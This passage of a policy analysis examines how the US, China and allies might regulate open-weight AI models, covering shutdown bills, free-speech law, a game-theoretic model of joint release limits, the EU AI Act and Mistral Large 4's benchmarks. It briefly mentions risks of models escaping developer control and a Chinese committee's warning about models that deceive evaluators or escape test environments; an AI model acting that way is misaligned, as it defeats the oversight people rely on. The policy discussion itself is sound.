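| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The system has caused certain catastrophic incidents |
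| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody would need to act, because the law itself would bar release | The model meets a definition that includes breaking into secured systems |

Under Anthropic's draft, the risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar scale, defining a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. A company that broke an emergency order could face civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, according to PolicyRisk. The bill would also make large developers publish and follow a framework covering their risk thresholds and deployment decisions, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Senate negotiators have been working on a separate draft that would let the federal government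 block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Emergency powers suit closed models better than open ones. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, officials can order the operator to switch it off immediately. They must act on an open model before it is published, when the harm may still be months away and a judge may not consider it imminent or even near-term. A law meant to cover open weights would therefore have to let officials act on what testers find a model can do.

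The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite problem. It would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. If this requirement applied to published weights, it would amount to a ban on publishing them, so Congress should decide deliberately whether it does.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, but President Trump can veto their bills. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

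### Is publishing weights protected speech?

Under the First Amendment, American courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before publication. They could therefore strike down a requirement to get a licence before publishing model weights, if they treated the weights as speech.

The leading cases concern source code, the text that programmers write. In the 1990s, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program. He sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the opinion is not binding. Other courts still adopted its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal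 City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that these cases don't protect weights. Engineers can read source code, but even an expert can't understand a model by reading the billions of numbers that make up its weights. People share weights mainly so that a computer can run the model. He allows exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest regulation. Even then, the government could win if it had an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary.

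But a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla told NTIA in 2024 that courts might find export controls on published weights unconstitutional. One argument for this view is that weights resemble scientific data, because researchers study them to learn how models work. Rozenshtein replies that most people don't use weights this way. His reply is persuasive for ordinary downloads, but it would be a weaker defense of a rule that also stopped researchers from sharing weights with each other.

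If China stopped releasing its best models openly, the US government could find it easier to defend limits on open releases in court. As long as anyone can download an equivalent Chinese model, a developer can argue that a US limit burdens its speech and protects nobody. Without those Chinese releases, the government could show that criminals had no other source. Its chances would be best if the rule applied only to models with specific dangerous abilities and left developers free to publish their papers and source code.

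### Why a limit might still fail

Weights already released would remain available, so a US limit could only be useful for abilities beyond those of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and other existing open models. Users may also find ways to get more out of the old weights, which would shorten any delay the limit caused, even if nobody released a new model.

Developers in other countries might fill the gap. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* estimates that Chinese companies supply practically all of today's up-to-date open language models, so no replacement is ready, but demand would attract one. Lawfare reports that after the June order on Anthropic's models, the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". A company could advertise a closed service the same way, so this doesn't show that Sakana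 would publish weights as capable as Kimi's. For the first few months after closure, the developers best placed to publish a stronger model would probably be American, and US law would have more influence than it has now over what criminals could download.

Beijing could also change its mind, since the draft export rules would let it decide on each release and resume approvals at any time. Suppose that, with probability *q*, Chinese developers start publishing again and equivalent weights appear after five months instead of 18. The expected wait is then 5*q* + 18(1 − *q*) months. With a cost of eight, the limit is worth having unless *q* is above about 77%. A limit could therefore be justified even if China would probably reverse its withdrawal, provided the costs were as low as in the example.

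But *q* would depend partly on US policy. If the US stopped all open releases of capable models, a Chinese company that resumed publishing its models would have the market to itself, and Beijing would have more reason to allow it. A limit on only a few dangerous abilities would leave such a company less of the market.

Washington would also need to recognise a real withdrawal from open release. Transpacifica suggests watching for companies that used to publish their best models and now release them only as services. Alibaba already fits that description, while Moonshot and DeepSeek do not.

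Chinese services would matter less for misuse than downloadable models do, but they would still compete with American developers for customers. An American company that lost customers to Alibaba's API could not win them back by keeping its own weights private.

### The case for publishing more

A Chinese withdrawal could also give the United States a reason to publish more. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* made this argument in July, after reports that Beijing was considering limits on its best models. It called China's move "Washington's opportunity" and urged the government to spread American technology so widely that the world could not do without it. The essay covers American AI in general, including closed models, and appeared before Beijing published its draft rules.

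A closed Chinese frontier would in some ways strengthen the argument for open weights. Just Security notes that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and that many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. If Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, an American developer could win these users with much less competition than it faces today. Outside developers would then build tools around the American model. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* explains that anyone can write tools that adapt an open model to a particular job, whereas the provider of a closed model will make only a limited number of them.

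It is weaker in another way. The American Conservative predicts that popular models will improve faster because users give their developers data and feedback. That works for a service, where the developer can see how people use the model, but the developer of a downloaded model sees nothing unless users choose to report back.

American open models could also hurt American closed ones. Dean Ball, the OpenAI strategist, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in the frontier, a claim that Truth on the Market disputes. If Ball is right, releasing more open models would shrink American developers' lead, and limiting releases would harm the country less than critics of limits fear.

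If China closed its best models, a comparable American open release would be the only new one of its kind, so its benefits and risks would both be greater. Serving the universities and start-ups that China would leave without new open models is a good reason to publish models that are strong at translation, office work and ordinary programming, but not one that can help make a biological weapon, since very few of these users need that ability. The US could therefore set a narrow limit on dangerous releases and still promote American open models, as long as developers could separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones, which is easier for biology than for hacking.

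### Would accepted risk come down again?

If foreign releases have led Western developers to accept more risk, ending those releases would not automatically reverse this. In the earlier example, five Chinese releases raised the risk of misuse from 100 to about 128. The risk would stay there if China stopped releasing models, because the existing weights would still be in circulation. A developer that allowed itself to add 5% to the existing risk could then add 6.4 units with its next model, compared with five before the Chinese releases began.

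Closure would make the same developer more cautious about new abilities, though. The developer could no longer justify releasing a model with a dangerous new skill by pointing to an open Chinese model that already had it, so the full added risk would be apparent. The risk it accepts would then rise more slowly, even if it did not fall.

Better defences could lower the existing risk. If owners repaired the flaws that old Chinese models can find, it might drop from 128 to 110, and a 5% allowance would shrink from 6.4 to 5.5. This would happen without any developer changing its policy, but only for dangers that defenders can reduce.

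A deliberate return to stricter standards is less likely. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax safeguards after a rival's release, but the conditions for doing so do not require it to restore them if such releases stop. By the time those releases stopped, customers would expect American companies to release open models regularly, and hosts and chip makers would be earning money from those models. Similar pressures may have contributed to Meta's reversal on Muse Spark.

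Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that criminals will use open models to do billions of dollars in damage, after which "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". Events so far give that forecast little support. Congress had passed no ban by early December, despite the DeepSeek-driven attacks CrowdStrike reported in October, though the damage may not have been large enough yet. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, so lawmakers might well act after a worse attack. A law passed in a panic could easily ban harmless models along with dangerous ones.

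Developers could make a relaxed safeguard easier to restore by agreeing to the conditions in advance. A company that relaxes a safeguard because of a foreign model could name the model and promise to restore the safeguard for its next release if no newer foreign equivalent appears within a year. Existing users would lose nothing, because the promise would apply only to unpublished weights.

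## Could Washington and Beijing limit open releases together?

If Beijing and Washington both limited the publication of dangerous weights, criminals could have to wait much longer to get them than if only Washington did. Joint limits look most feasible for models that could help someone make biological weapons, because releasing one could hurt both countries and would win neither many customers. But as of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public record of the two governments discussing limits on open weights.

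### The choice each government faces

Suppose developers in the United States and China can build a model that would seriously help criminals. Each government either permits its developers to publish the weights or limits publication. If anyone publishes, each country suffers harm *H* from misuse. A second release adds no harm, because criminals need only one copy. A country gains *B* in sales and influence if both publish, and a larger amount *S* if it publishes alone. A country that holds back while the other publishes loses *L*, because its users move to the other's models.

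| | China permits | China limits |
|---|---|---|
| **US permits** | Both get B − H | US gets S − H, China gets −L − H |
| **US limits** | US gets −L − H, China gets S − H | Both get 0 |

If China permits publication, the United States suffers *H* whatever it does, so it does better to publish and gain *B* than to hold back and lose *L*. The same is true for Beijing. Fear of misuse therefore gives neither government a reason to hold back alone. If China limits publication, Washington's choice depends on whether *S* − *H* is greater than zero, and so on how harmful the release would be.

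Here are the results for one country with invented values of *S* = 6, *B* = 2 and *L* = 2:

| Harm (H) | Publishes alone | Both limit | Both publish | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| 10 | −4 | 0 | −8 | −12 |

When the harm is 1, both countries are better off publishing, and there is nothing to negotiate. When it is 4, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by publishing, whatever the other does, but if both publish, each gets −2 instead of the zero they would get if both held back. When it is 10, they have an assurance problem, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In general, the dilemma arises when *H* is between *B* and *S*, and the assurance problem when *H* is greater than *S*.

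Governments that distrust each other can still fail to solve an assurance problem. Holding back is the better choice for one side only if the chance that the other will also hold back exceeds (*B* + *L*) / (*B* + *L* + *H* − *S*). This threshold is 50% when the harm is 10 and about 29% when it is 16.

The two governments may also estimate the harm differently. If Washington puts it at 10 and Beijing at 4, Beijing will permit publication whatever Washington does. Washington will expect this and permit publication too.

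Both governments could still hold back in a prisoner's dilemma, because they face the choice again every few months as developers reach new abilities. With a harm of 4, a government that permits open releases while the other holds back gains 2 once. If the other then stops holding back, both get −2 in every later round, so the first of those rounds cancels the gain. The threat of retaliation works only if each government can see what the other permits and expects the arrangement to last.

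### Which facts decide?

The main question is whether a release would harm a country more than being the only one to publish would benefit it. The answer probably varies by model capability.

Few customers need a model that can design a dangerous virus, so publishing one would earn little. A virus designed with it could also spread back to the country that published the model. Biological design is therefore probably an assurance problem.

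Hacking looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. A model's hacking ability is hard to separate from its programming ability, which customers want, and owners can repair software over time. A government may also expect attackers to aim mostly at its rivals. The DeepSeek-driven attacks reported in October came from a group linked to China, so Beijing may not count them as harm.

If there is an even chance that a developer in a third country will publish an equivalent model anyway, joint restraint by Washington and Beijing prevents only 5 of an expected harm of 10. That is less than the 6 either country could gain by publishing alone, so an assurance problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

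Nobody has measured these amounts, but the governments' decisions give some indication. Beijing has promised near-automatic approval for open releases, and the White House reportedly exempted open-weight models from its safety tests. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States needed more open models to counter China, according to América TeVé's *Estrategia global de seguridad de IA depende de cooperación EEUU-China*. Both governments seem to think that publishing today's models is worth the risk. Beijing may judge narrower, more dangerous abilities differently, since it has drafted a ban on exporting some malicious-code technology.

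### What the governments have said

American officials have presented the talks largely as a way to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists. During the May summit in Beijing, Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol for this purpose (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). According to Semafor's *Debatable*, he wanted to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Taken literally, that goal would rule out publishing the models' weights. But officials were then alarmed mainly by Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model.

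The closest thing to a record that open weights were on the agenda also dates from May. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that planned regular meetings would cover attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. Neither government confirmed this, and "tools" could mean hacking software as well as models.

By September, Washington's agenda had moved towards cyberattacks and distillation. The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026) cites a source saying American officials had suggested asking developers in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the governments to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Boston 25 News' *Bessent*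 (2026)).

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to such a channel in Washington days later. They also set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages from both governments' statements. The passages are nearly identical, except that Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and neither mentions open weights.

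In October, China's commerce ministry gave misuse by non-state actors as one reason for its draft export rules. Its spokesperson added that the controls would "promote international governance of AI", according to The Straits Times. The ministry did not propose that other countries adopt similar controls or offer to negotiate its own.

Bessent came closer to discussing limits on open releases in early November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must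 always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

It is unclear whether the promised dialogue session took place. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described it on 24 November as due that month. Abiri argued that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Discussing those requirements would be more useful for open weights, because nobody can recall them after release.

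### Parallel rules or an agreement

The two governments could each write their own rules and watch what the other does, without signing an agreement. Either could tighten or relax its rules at will, and Trump would not have to defend a treaty.

Washington and Beijing already worry about some of the same things. Technology analyst Poe Zhao writes in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that a Chinese standards committee has warned of models that deceive evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves. The committee's warning is only guidance, though. China's binding rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a developer that only publishes weights might fall outside them. The committee has also begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models,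 according to Homeland Security News Wire.

Beijing is closer than Washington to being able to limit open releases, because its draft export rules would let it refuse to license them, while no US law requires a licence.

If Washington and Beijing wrote their rules separately, the thresholds would probably differ. If Beijing restricted models by size and Washington by hacking ability, a small Chinese model that was good at hacking could be legal to publish in China but not in the United States. Criminals everywhere would download it, so the laxer rule would in effect apply in both countries.

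An explicit agreement could avoid this by naming a few abilities that would bar a model's release and a common test for each. For example, neither government would let anyone publish weights that, with or without fine-tuning, could give a novice substantial help in designing a dangerous virus. The agreement would also need to specify how much fine-tuning the testers must try, what result counts as a failure, and what either side may do if the other breaks the agreement.

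In 2024 the two governments reached a narrow agreement that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence that they could agree to limit open releases, because neither country lost customers by making the nuclear agreement. Rush Doshi, who led the American side in the talks that began in 2023, said Beijing had limited what the talks could achieve by sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency.

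*The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), an essay in The Wire China by the researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, recommends starting with a regular working group of technical experts. If it succeeded, the group could develop shared standards for high-risk open models and later, perhaps, limits on particular abilities. That order makes sense because the governments can't agree to forbid an ability until their experts agree on how to measure it. The governments should start with biology, where developers would give up the least by holding back, and rely on parallel rules for hacking until someone finds a better way to separate it from ordinary programming.

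### Could each side check on the other?

Open releases are unusually easy to monitor because a developer that wants people to use its weights has to tell them where to find the file. American officials would learn of a major Chinese release almost immediately. CAISI could then download the model, fine-tune it and test it for the forbidden ability. Loke and Casper stress that researchers anywhere can do this without trusting the other country or building special facilities there.

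Such a test comes after publication, so it can expose a breach and justify a response, but it can't get the weights back. It would help if each government also tested its own developers' models before release and told the other the results, without handing over the weights. Once a model was public, the other government could repeat the tests to check whether the results had been reported honestly.

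Results could still differ without anyone cheating, since a tester with better prompts or more computing power may find an ability that another missed. Sharing the tests is also risky, because a detailed set of questions about making a virus more dangerous could help someone do it. Only a few laboratories in each country should hold such questions.

Secret transfers are much harder to detect. A company or government could pass weights to a friendly state or a hacking group, which could run them on its own machines. Other countries might suspect a transfer only after an attack, and even then the evidence could be ambiguous. The evidence from the October attacks, for example, left it unclear how the group behind them ran DeepSeek's model.

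An anonymous upload would raise a similar problem. If the weights of a restricted Chinese model appeared online, Washington would not know whether Beijing had arranged it, an employee had leaked the file, or a thief had stolen it. The governments could prepare by exchanging hashes of their restricted models, which identify a file without revealing its contents. A matching hash would show which developer's model it was, but not who released it. Fine-tuning the model would change the hash and prevent a match.

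The two governments could ban possessing such models instead of publishing them, but then they would need inspectors inside each other's laboratories. Zhao notes that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that current rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such a role, but US regulation does not require it.

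A limit that covers only publication would therefore do little to stop secret transfers. That gap is tolerable for ordinary cybercrime, because a secret transfer reaches far fewer criminals than a public download. It is more serious for biological misuse, where a single recipient could do enormous damage.

### If Beijing acts first

China could also withhold its best weights without any agreement. Washington would then not have to worry about Chinese developers publishing while American ones held back, and its decision would depend on whether the gain from being the only one of the two to publish exceeded the harm. The harm would almost certainly outweigh the gain for a model that helps people make biological weapons.

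Washington could offer to match China's limit on open releases for a few dangerous abilities if Beijing kept it in place. Beijing would then have less reason to resume publication, because its developers would not be leaving that part of the market to American ones. But Washington should not offer concessions, such as on chips, in exchange for a withdrawal that Chinese companies had already made for commercial reasons.

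### Why sceptics expect it to fail

One objection is that Beijing would lose influence by committing to limits. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a new AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. Homeland Security News Wire argues that such a body could help China spread its open models and control who gets them. A promise to the United States would reduce the freedom that Beijing's draft export rules would give it, though very little if the promise covered only biological weapons.

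Senator Richard Blumenthal doubts that China is a trustworthy partner and expects a dialogue to lead to intellectual property theft. That is a good reason not to exchange unpublished weights or training methods, but the governments can check each other's public releases without exchanging either.

Developers in other countries could also publish what the two governments had forbidden. This is a smaller problem now than it may become, because the most likely publishers are still Chinese and American. An agreement would have to include other countries before their developers caught up.

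Washington's own attitude may be the biggest obstacle to joint limits. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. The same week, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted safety rules and would work together on reasonable ones, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to talk, but calls an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

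Beijing has its own reasons to be suspicious. Bessent said in May that Washington would not be discussing AI with China if China were ahead. He also said the United States would put its own practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world". Loke and Casper warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards as a weapon. A test that only Chinese models failed would look like a weapon, so the same tests would have to apply to models from Meta and OpenAI.

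Supporters of an agreement reply that both governments fear misuse by people neither controls. Bessent and the Chinese commerce ministry have both said so, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security warned in September that AI could be used for cyberattacks. But he singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not the open ones Chinese companies publish. The shared fear is a good reason to negotiate, but it does not yet show that either government would give up an open release it wanted. Beijing could provide better evidence by refusing automatic approval to a Chinese model that failed a biological test.

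## What would each case mean for US allies?

Most US allies have no developer that can match the best American or Chinese models, so they depend on one country or the other for advanced AI. Downloadable weights are their main protection against a supplier that cuts them off. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, many allies would lose more than the United States. They also have less reason to support American limits on open releases, although criminals attack their hospitals and companies too.

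### Why allies want weights of their own

The G7 leaders met in France in June 2026, days after the Commerce Department's order shut foreign users out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". According to the National Law Review, he meant damage both to American AI companies and to the economies that build on their models.

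Boursorama's *Du G7 à VivaTech, la souveraineté numérique au coeur des débats* reports that Macron wanted better regulation to keep the most advanced models from authoritarian regimes and attackers. He objected that Washington had treated allies like everyone else. He asked for cooperation between the democracies' security agencies and promised more money for French AI in case that failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026).

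American courts can affect foreign customers too. In January, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for a copyright case. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* uses the order to show that a service's operator, and sometimes a court, controls its records. A ministry that runs a model on its own computers keeps the records itself.

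US allies have few alternatives to American and Chinese models. The National Law Review cites estimates that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier development. American organisations released 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese organisations released 35, and no other country released more than eight. Even some models that governments promote as "sovereign", meaning under national control, are based on foreign models. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and the current version of Singapore's SEA-LION are both built on Alibaba's Qwen.

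Saif Khan, an expert quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected the June order to make much of the world somewhat more likely to prefer Chinese open weights. He said this while Fable was still unavailable abroad, and his forecast is not evidence that customers switched.

Downloading a model also gives only partial protection. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese weights uncritically replace one dependency with another. A German company can keep its copy of Kimi forever, but it needs Moonshot to publish a better one. It also has to supply its own computing power, usually with American chips. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* points out that having users supply the computing power suits Beijing, because China doesn't have enough to run the models for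 the whole world.

*Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts a July Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to Chinese models, and that the options included barring public release. The ministry published draft export rules in October. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights? Implications for AI Sovereignty*, Vivek Chilukuri, also of CNAS, describes the draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights.

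Washington's own offer to allies is the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of American companies compete for federal support to sell packages of chips, models and software abroad. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argued in April that the programme's success may depend on whether it meets foreign demand for control. Two months later, the order on Anthropic's models gave buyers a reason to doubt that it would. Packages built around American open weights would ease that doubt more than closed services would.

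### How the EU treats open models

The EU's AI Act already covers Chinese open models. It applies to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, but exempts open-source ones from some duties. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

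| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documents for regulators and for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

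A developer loses the exemption if its model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that risk when training takes at least 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. By the usual approximation, Kimi K3, which activates 104 billion weights, would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash activates only 16 billion and would need about 104 trillion. Alibaba used about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025, so the presumption probably covers Kimi K3 but not V4.1-Flash. It could therefore fail to cover the kind of cheap model that attackers have preferred.

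A model also loses the exemption if its licence is too restrictive. In its July 2025 guidance, the Commission excluded licences that require separate agreements for particular commercial uses. DeepSeek's MIT licence qualifies for the exemption, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's probably doesn't because of its condition for large commercial hosts.

### Can Brussels reach a developer in Beijing?

On paper, the Act can cover a Chinese developer that has no European office. It applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market in the course of business, even for free, and offering a public download can count as doing so. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, test models, require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

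These powers matter most to companies that earn money in Europe. Moonshot sells subscriptions and API access, so it has sales to protect. A developer that only posts weights could ignore a fine, which the Commission would have trouble collecting in China. An order to withdraw a model might at least lead European hosts to stop offering it.

A Chinese developer could also exclude Europe from its licence, as Tencent did with several earlier models that it did not license for use in the EU, Britain or South Korea. Under the Commission's guidance, a European company that built such a model into a product for the EU market would count as the model's provider and take on the provider's duties. Normally, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training computation. Multiverse Computing can therefore probably compress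 and resell GLM models without becoming responsible for how Z.ai trained them.

The exemption thus works well for a European business that wants to use Chinese weights, but the Act does little to prevent a dangerous release. If a Chinese developer doesn't cooperate, the EU can act only after the weights are public.

### Mistral Large 4

The best European alternative is Large 4, from the French company Mistral, which offered it as a preview service on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, and that it handles every official EU language. The licence is free except for companies that sell hosting of the model. That exception may disqualify Mistral from the AI Act's open-source exemption, as a similar condition probably disqualifies Moonshot.

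Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. Independent tests of the preview were less flattering. These are the results on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as given in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*:

| Model | Score | Total weights | Cost per test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | 1 trillion | $0.13 |
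| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 45 | 753 billion | $2.01 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 44 | 2.8 trillion | $2.00 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | 320 billion | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 39 | 552 billion | $0.27 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 38 | 1.05 trillion | $1.13 |

Xiaomi's model is about the same size as Mistral's Large 4, scores eight points higher and costs about a ninth as much per task. But Large 4 is cheaper than Kimi K3, and Artificial Analysis ranked it as the best model from outside the United States and China. Mistral then trained it for three more weeks, which raised its coding and cyber defence scores (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Cornelißen still places the finished version behind the best Chinese open models.

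Large 4 did best on CyberGym-E2E-AA, a cybersecurity test, where its preview scored 82% and Xiaomi's model scored 79%. Mistral advertised the 82% as the highest score of any model. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% and 1% after declining some of the tasks, so the ranking partly reflects which models refuse. On another test in the same group, Large 4 scored 16% and Astra scored 37%.

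A model like this is good enough for many public bodies. A ministry translating Danish and Polish documents may care more about having a European supplier than about eight points on an index. Governments and universities have already built on Mistral's earlier models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland.

Whether Mistral can keep up is less certain. In September it announced a €3 billion funding round that included money from the EU and Samsung. France is also trying to find it customers. In June the French finance ministry started an initiative to steer large European buyers towards European suppliers. But Macron, Mistral's most prominent supporter, leaves office in 2027. On 3 December he was still urging Europe to invest faster to keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron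 urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026).

### South Korea and India

South Korea has been strict about DeepSeek's service and about the origins of its own national models. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there after the privacy regulator raised concerns about personal data, and the app returned in April. The suspension did not affect the model weights. The National Law Review reports that the government also dropped the internet company Naver from its national model programme because Naver had relied on pre-trained components it had not developed independently. Building everything at home costs more and takes longer than adapting Qwen, but it means Beijing can't cut off access to later models.

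India, a partner of the United States but not a treaty ally, has been more willing to use Chinese weights. In January 2025 its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that Indian servers would host DeepSeek's models to address privacy concerns. Around the same time, the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. In both cases officials treated foreign-run services as the danger, whether American or Chinese, and Vaishnaw treated local hosting as a remedy.

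Since China published its draft rules, Indian commentators have worried about depending on either China or the United States. In The Indian Express article *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, a fellow at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments in India, Europe and the Gulf develop open models together. Indian companies would also build products that can switch easily between models. The proposal is not government policy.

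A commercial partnership already resembles it. In March 2026, Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition to develop open frontier models with Mistral, the Indian company Sarvam and others (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Nvidia sells the chips such models run on, so it has good reason to keep the coalition going. But an American company leads the coalition, and its members would still be exposed to American chip controls.

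### If Chinese weights stay free

In the open case, allies have to decide how far to follow American restrictions on using Chinese models. For power grids, weapons and intelligence work, they have the same reasons as Washington for a ban.

A general ban would hurt US allies more than the United States. An American company that gave up Qwen could switch to a closed American model with little fear that the US government would cut it off. A French company would have to accept that risk or use Mistral. At the prices in the table, a million tasks would cost $130,000 with Xiaomi's model and $1.13 million with Mistral's Large 4.

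But allies may not have a free choice. If Congress adopted the House committees' proposals, a German contractor would have to keep Chinese models out of its work for American agencies, even if German law allowed them. Many European companies also rent computing from American cloud providers. Z.ai offers its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times. If Washington made hosts liable for Chinese models and Amazon dropped them everywhere, European customers would lose that access without any decision by their own governments. They could still download the weights but would have to run them on other computers.

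Most allies would do best to bar Chinese models from their most sensitive systems, allow local copies elsewhere, and test them publicly. Britain is well placed to help with testing because AISI already measures what Chinese models can do in cyberattacks.

### If Chinese developers withhold them

In the closed case, an ally that wanted a frontier model would have to rent one from an American or a Chinese company. Thorbecke expects the loss of open Chinese models to hurt foreign start-ups and research institutes more than the Chinese AI industry.

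Many European organisations could not realistically use a Chinese service. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so a hospital could not easily send patient records there. The Chinese developer could solve this by installing its model in a European data centre, but that would count as an export under Beijing's draft. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute quoted by Shivam, thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud providers. The hospital would then have to choose between an American service, an ageing Chinese model that it can download, and Mistral.

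American companies would gain customers, and Washington would gain influence over those customers. The June order would be a stronger threat if foreign users had no recent Chinese model to download. Allies could reduce that risk by negotiating a guarantee in advance, such as a contract that requires notice before any cut-off and lets approved hospitals and security teams keep access. A future administration could break such a promise, so allied governments would still want a model they could run themselves.

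If China's best models close, US allies could fund a replacement more easily than a rival to GPT-6 Astra. The best Chinese downloads would stop improving, apart from what users could add, so Mistral could match Xiaomi's model by gaining eight points on the index, without having to keep up with a better release every few months. Allies would do better to pool their money and computing than to pay for a dozen weaker national models. Hardware would remain their main weakness, as the National Law Review finds that every credible national project runs on Nvidia's.

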